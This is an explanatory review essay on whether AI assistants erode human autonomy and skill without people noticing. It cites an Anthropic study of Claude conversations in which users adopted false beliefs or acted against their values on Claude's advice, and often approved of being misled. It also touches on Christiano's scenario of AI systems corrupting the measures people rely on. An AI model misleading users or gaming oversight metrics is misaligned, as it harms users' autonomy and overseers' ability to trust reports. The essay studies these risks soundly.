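| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

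About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018%). They think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, wrongly flagging another 1 in 2,000 conversations would double the estimate.

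Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave a thumbs up less often than average when they seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written.

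The researchers often identified distorted actions by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs up. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people notice when their actions stop being their own. They are better evidence that people don't notice when their beliefs become distorted, since a user who knew that Claude had misled him would have been unlikely to approve.

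Anthropic emphasises that users weren't passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the right, and usually accepted the answer, so any inborn dislike of being controlled may not have been triggered.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to reduce the user's autonomy became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users may have become more dependent, become more willing to discuss personal problems, or changed which conversations they rated, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether anyone lost autonomy gradually, because it examined each conversation separately.

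### Skill and people's sense of it

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides fairly direct evidence that people can misjudge how much they rely on AI. Across three studies, 2,691 participants did simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. They often used AI when it was inefficient. On average, they used it more than they thought they did and overestimated the time and effort it saved. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again in the same session.

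*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people with access to a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. This doesn't show whether they would also have misjudged their ability without the model.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how people perform after they lose access to AI help. In one, 354 Americans were given 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for answers to the first 12, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

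Part of that difference came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment with 667 people, they tested everyone's ability before giving anyone the AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in problems skipped no longer was. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who said they asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these two groups might explain the gap.

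Good results with AI can make people overrate their own skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked. Those who had asked were faster with AI than they later were without it, so any of them who judged their own skill by their results with AI would have overrated it. People chose whether to use AI, however, and weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

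*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds at the end. Players with AI averaged 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it, and rated their performance higher. When the AI users played without AI, their advantage was only 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). Among them, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it. Their high ratings, though accurate for the assisted game, would have been a poor guide to how they would play alone.

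AI can strengthen or weaken people's skills, and how they use it seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a study in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they were later tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts. In another study, of 120 people, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally.

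### Testing for a loss that nobody notices

Critics can object that a claim of unnoticed decline can't be tested, because its supporters can take complaints as evidence that the decline is real and a lack of complaints as evidence that it is well hidden.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a lack of complaints as evidence, but instruments can detect a change that the people living through it don't notice. Heinzmann didn't feel the mercury warming around his fingers, but a thermometer recorded it. Similarly, independent measures of skill or influence can fall while people's ratings of themselves stay level. The claim would be wrong if the measures didn't fall, or if the ratings fell with them.

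Researchers could test this directly by recruiting 1,200 adults who rarely use AI and following them for a year. They would randomly assign 400 to work without an AI assistant, 400 to receive a full assistant on the first day, and 400 to receive one that takes over another part of their work each month. Every three months, everyone would choose between two tenancy agreements, plan a household budget and write a letter of complaint, all without AI. Before starting the tasks, they would predict their score out of 100. Examiners who didn't know each person's group would mark the work.

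| Compared with people without an assistant, measured scores | Predicted scores | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Stay level | People lost skill without noticing |
| Fall | Fall equally | People lost skill and noticed |
| Stay level | Fall | People perceived a loss that hadn't happened |
| Stay level | Stay level | No loss |

Comparing changes between groups matters because many people overrate themselves from the start. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups.

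The last two groups would test the boiling frog story. Suppose both lost 10 points, but people who got the full assistant at once lowered their predictions by 8 points, while those who got it in stages lowered theirs by only 2. The gradual introduction would then have hidden most of the loss. At the end, the researchers could show each person her first letter beside her latest. If she immediately saw that the first was better, she could recognise the difference and had only lacked a comparison.

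Skill is only part of autonomy, so participants could also rate how much they make their own decisions, with anchoring vignettes to check whether their use of the scale had changed. Testing whether their choices still fit their values would be harder, because people can change their values for good reasons.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that researchers don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people exert influence from AI that replaces their influence. Christiano's scenario is harder to test because the figures might become unreliable. Researchers would need measures that no AI system had a reason to improve, such as surprise inspections or their own surveys of crime victims. If someone dismissed those measures too,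 whatever they showed, that version of the claim would be untestable.

### What the public has noticed

Many people are openly worried about AI, so they have noticed at least some of the change. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), 49% used AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% thought it would make their personal data less secure.

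Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, based on a 2025 survey, reports that a majority said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research: Americans want AI out of their personal lives* puts that share at 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control. Many of these people may be resigned to AI, but they must be aware of it.

These surveys contradict the idea that nobody notices, but they are consistent with Christiano's expectation that many people would vaguely sense that something had gone wrong without being able to direct their demands for reform well. The rise in chatbot use despite widespread concern suggests that awareness alone doesn't stop people from adopting AI. Competition could explain this, but a simpler possible explanation is that people find chatbots useful.

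Worrying about AI in general also differs from noticing a change in oneself. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents in the 2026 survey expected AI to affect society negatively, but only 31% expected it to affect their own lives negatively. Some people may be right to expect to do better than others. But someone can also worry that AI is weakening people's judgment without realising how often she asks it for advice herself.
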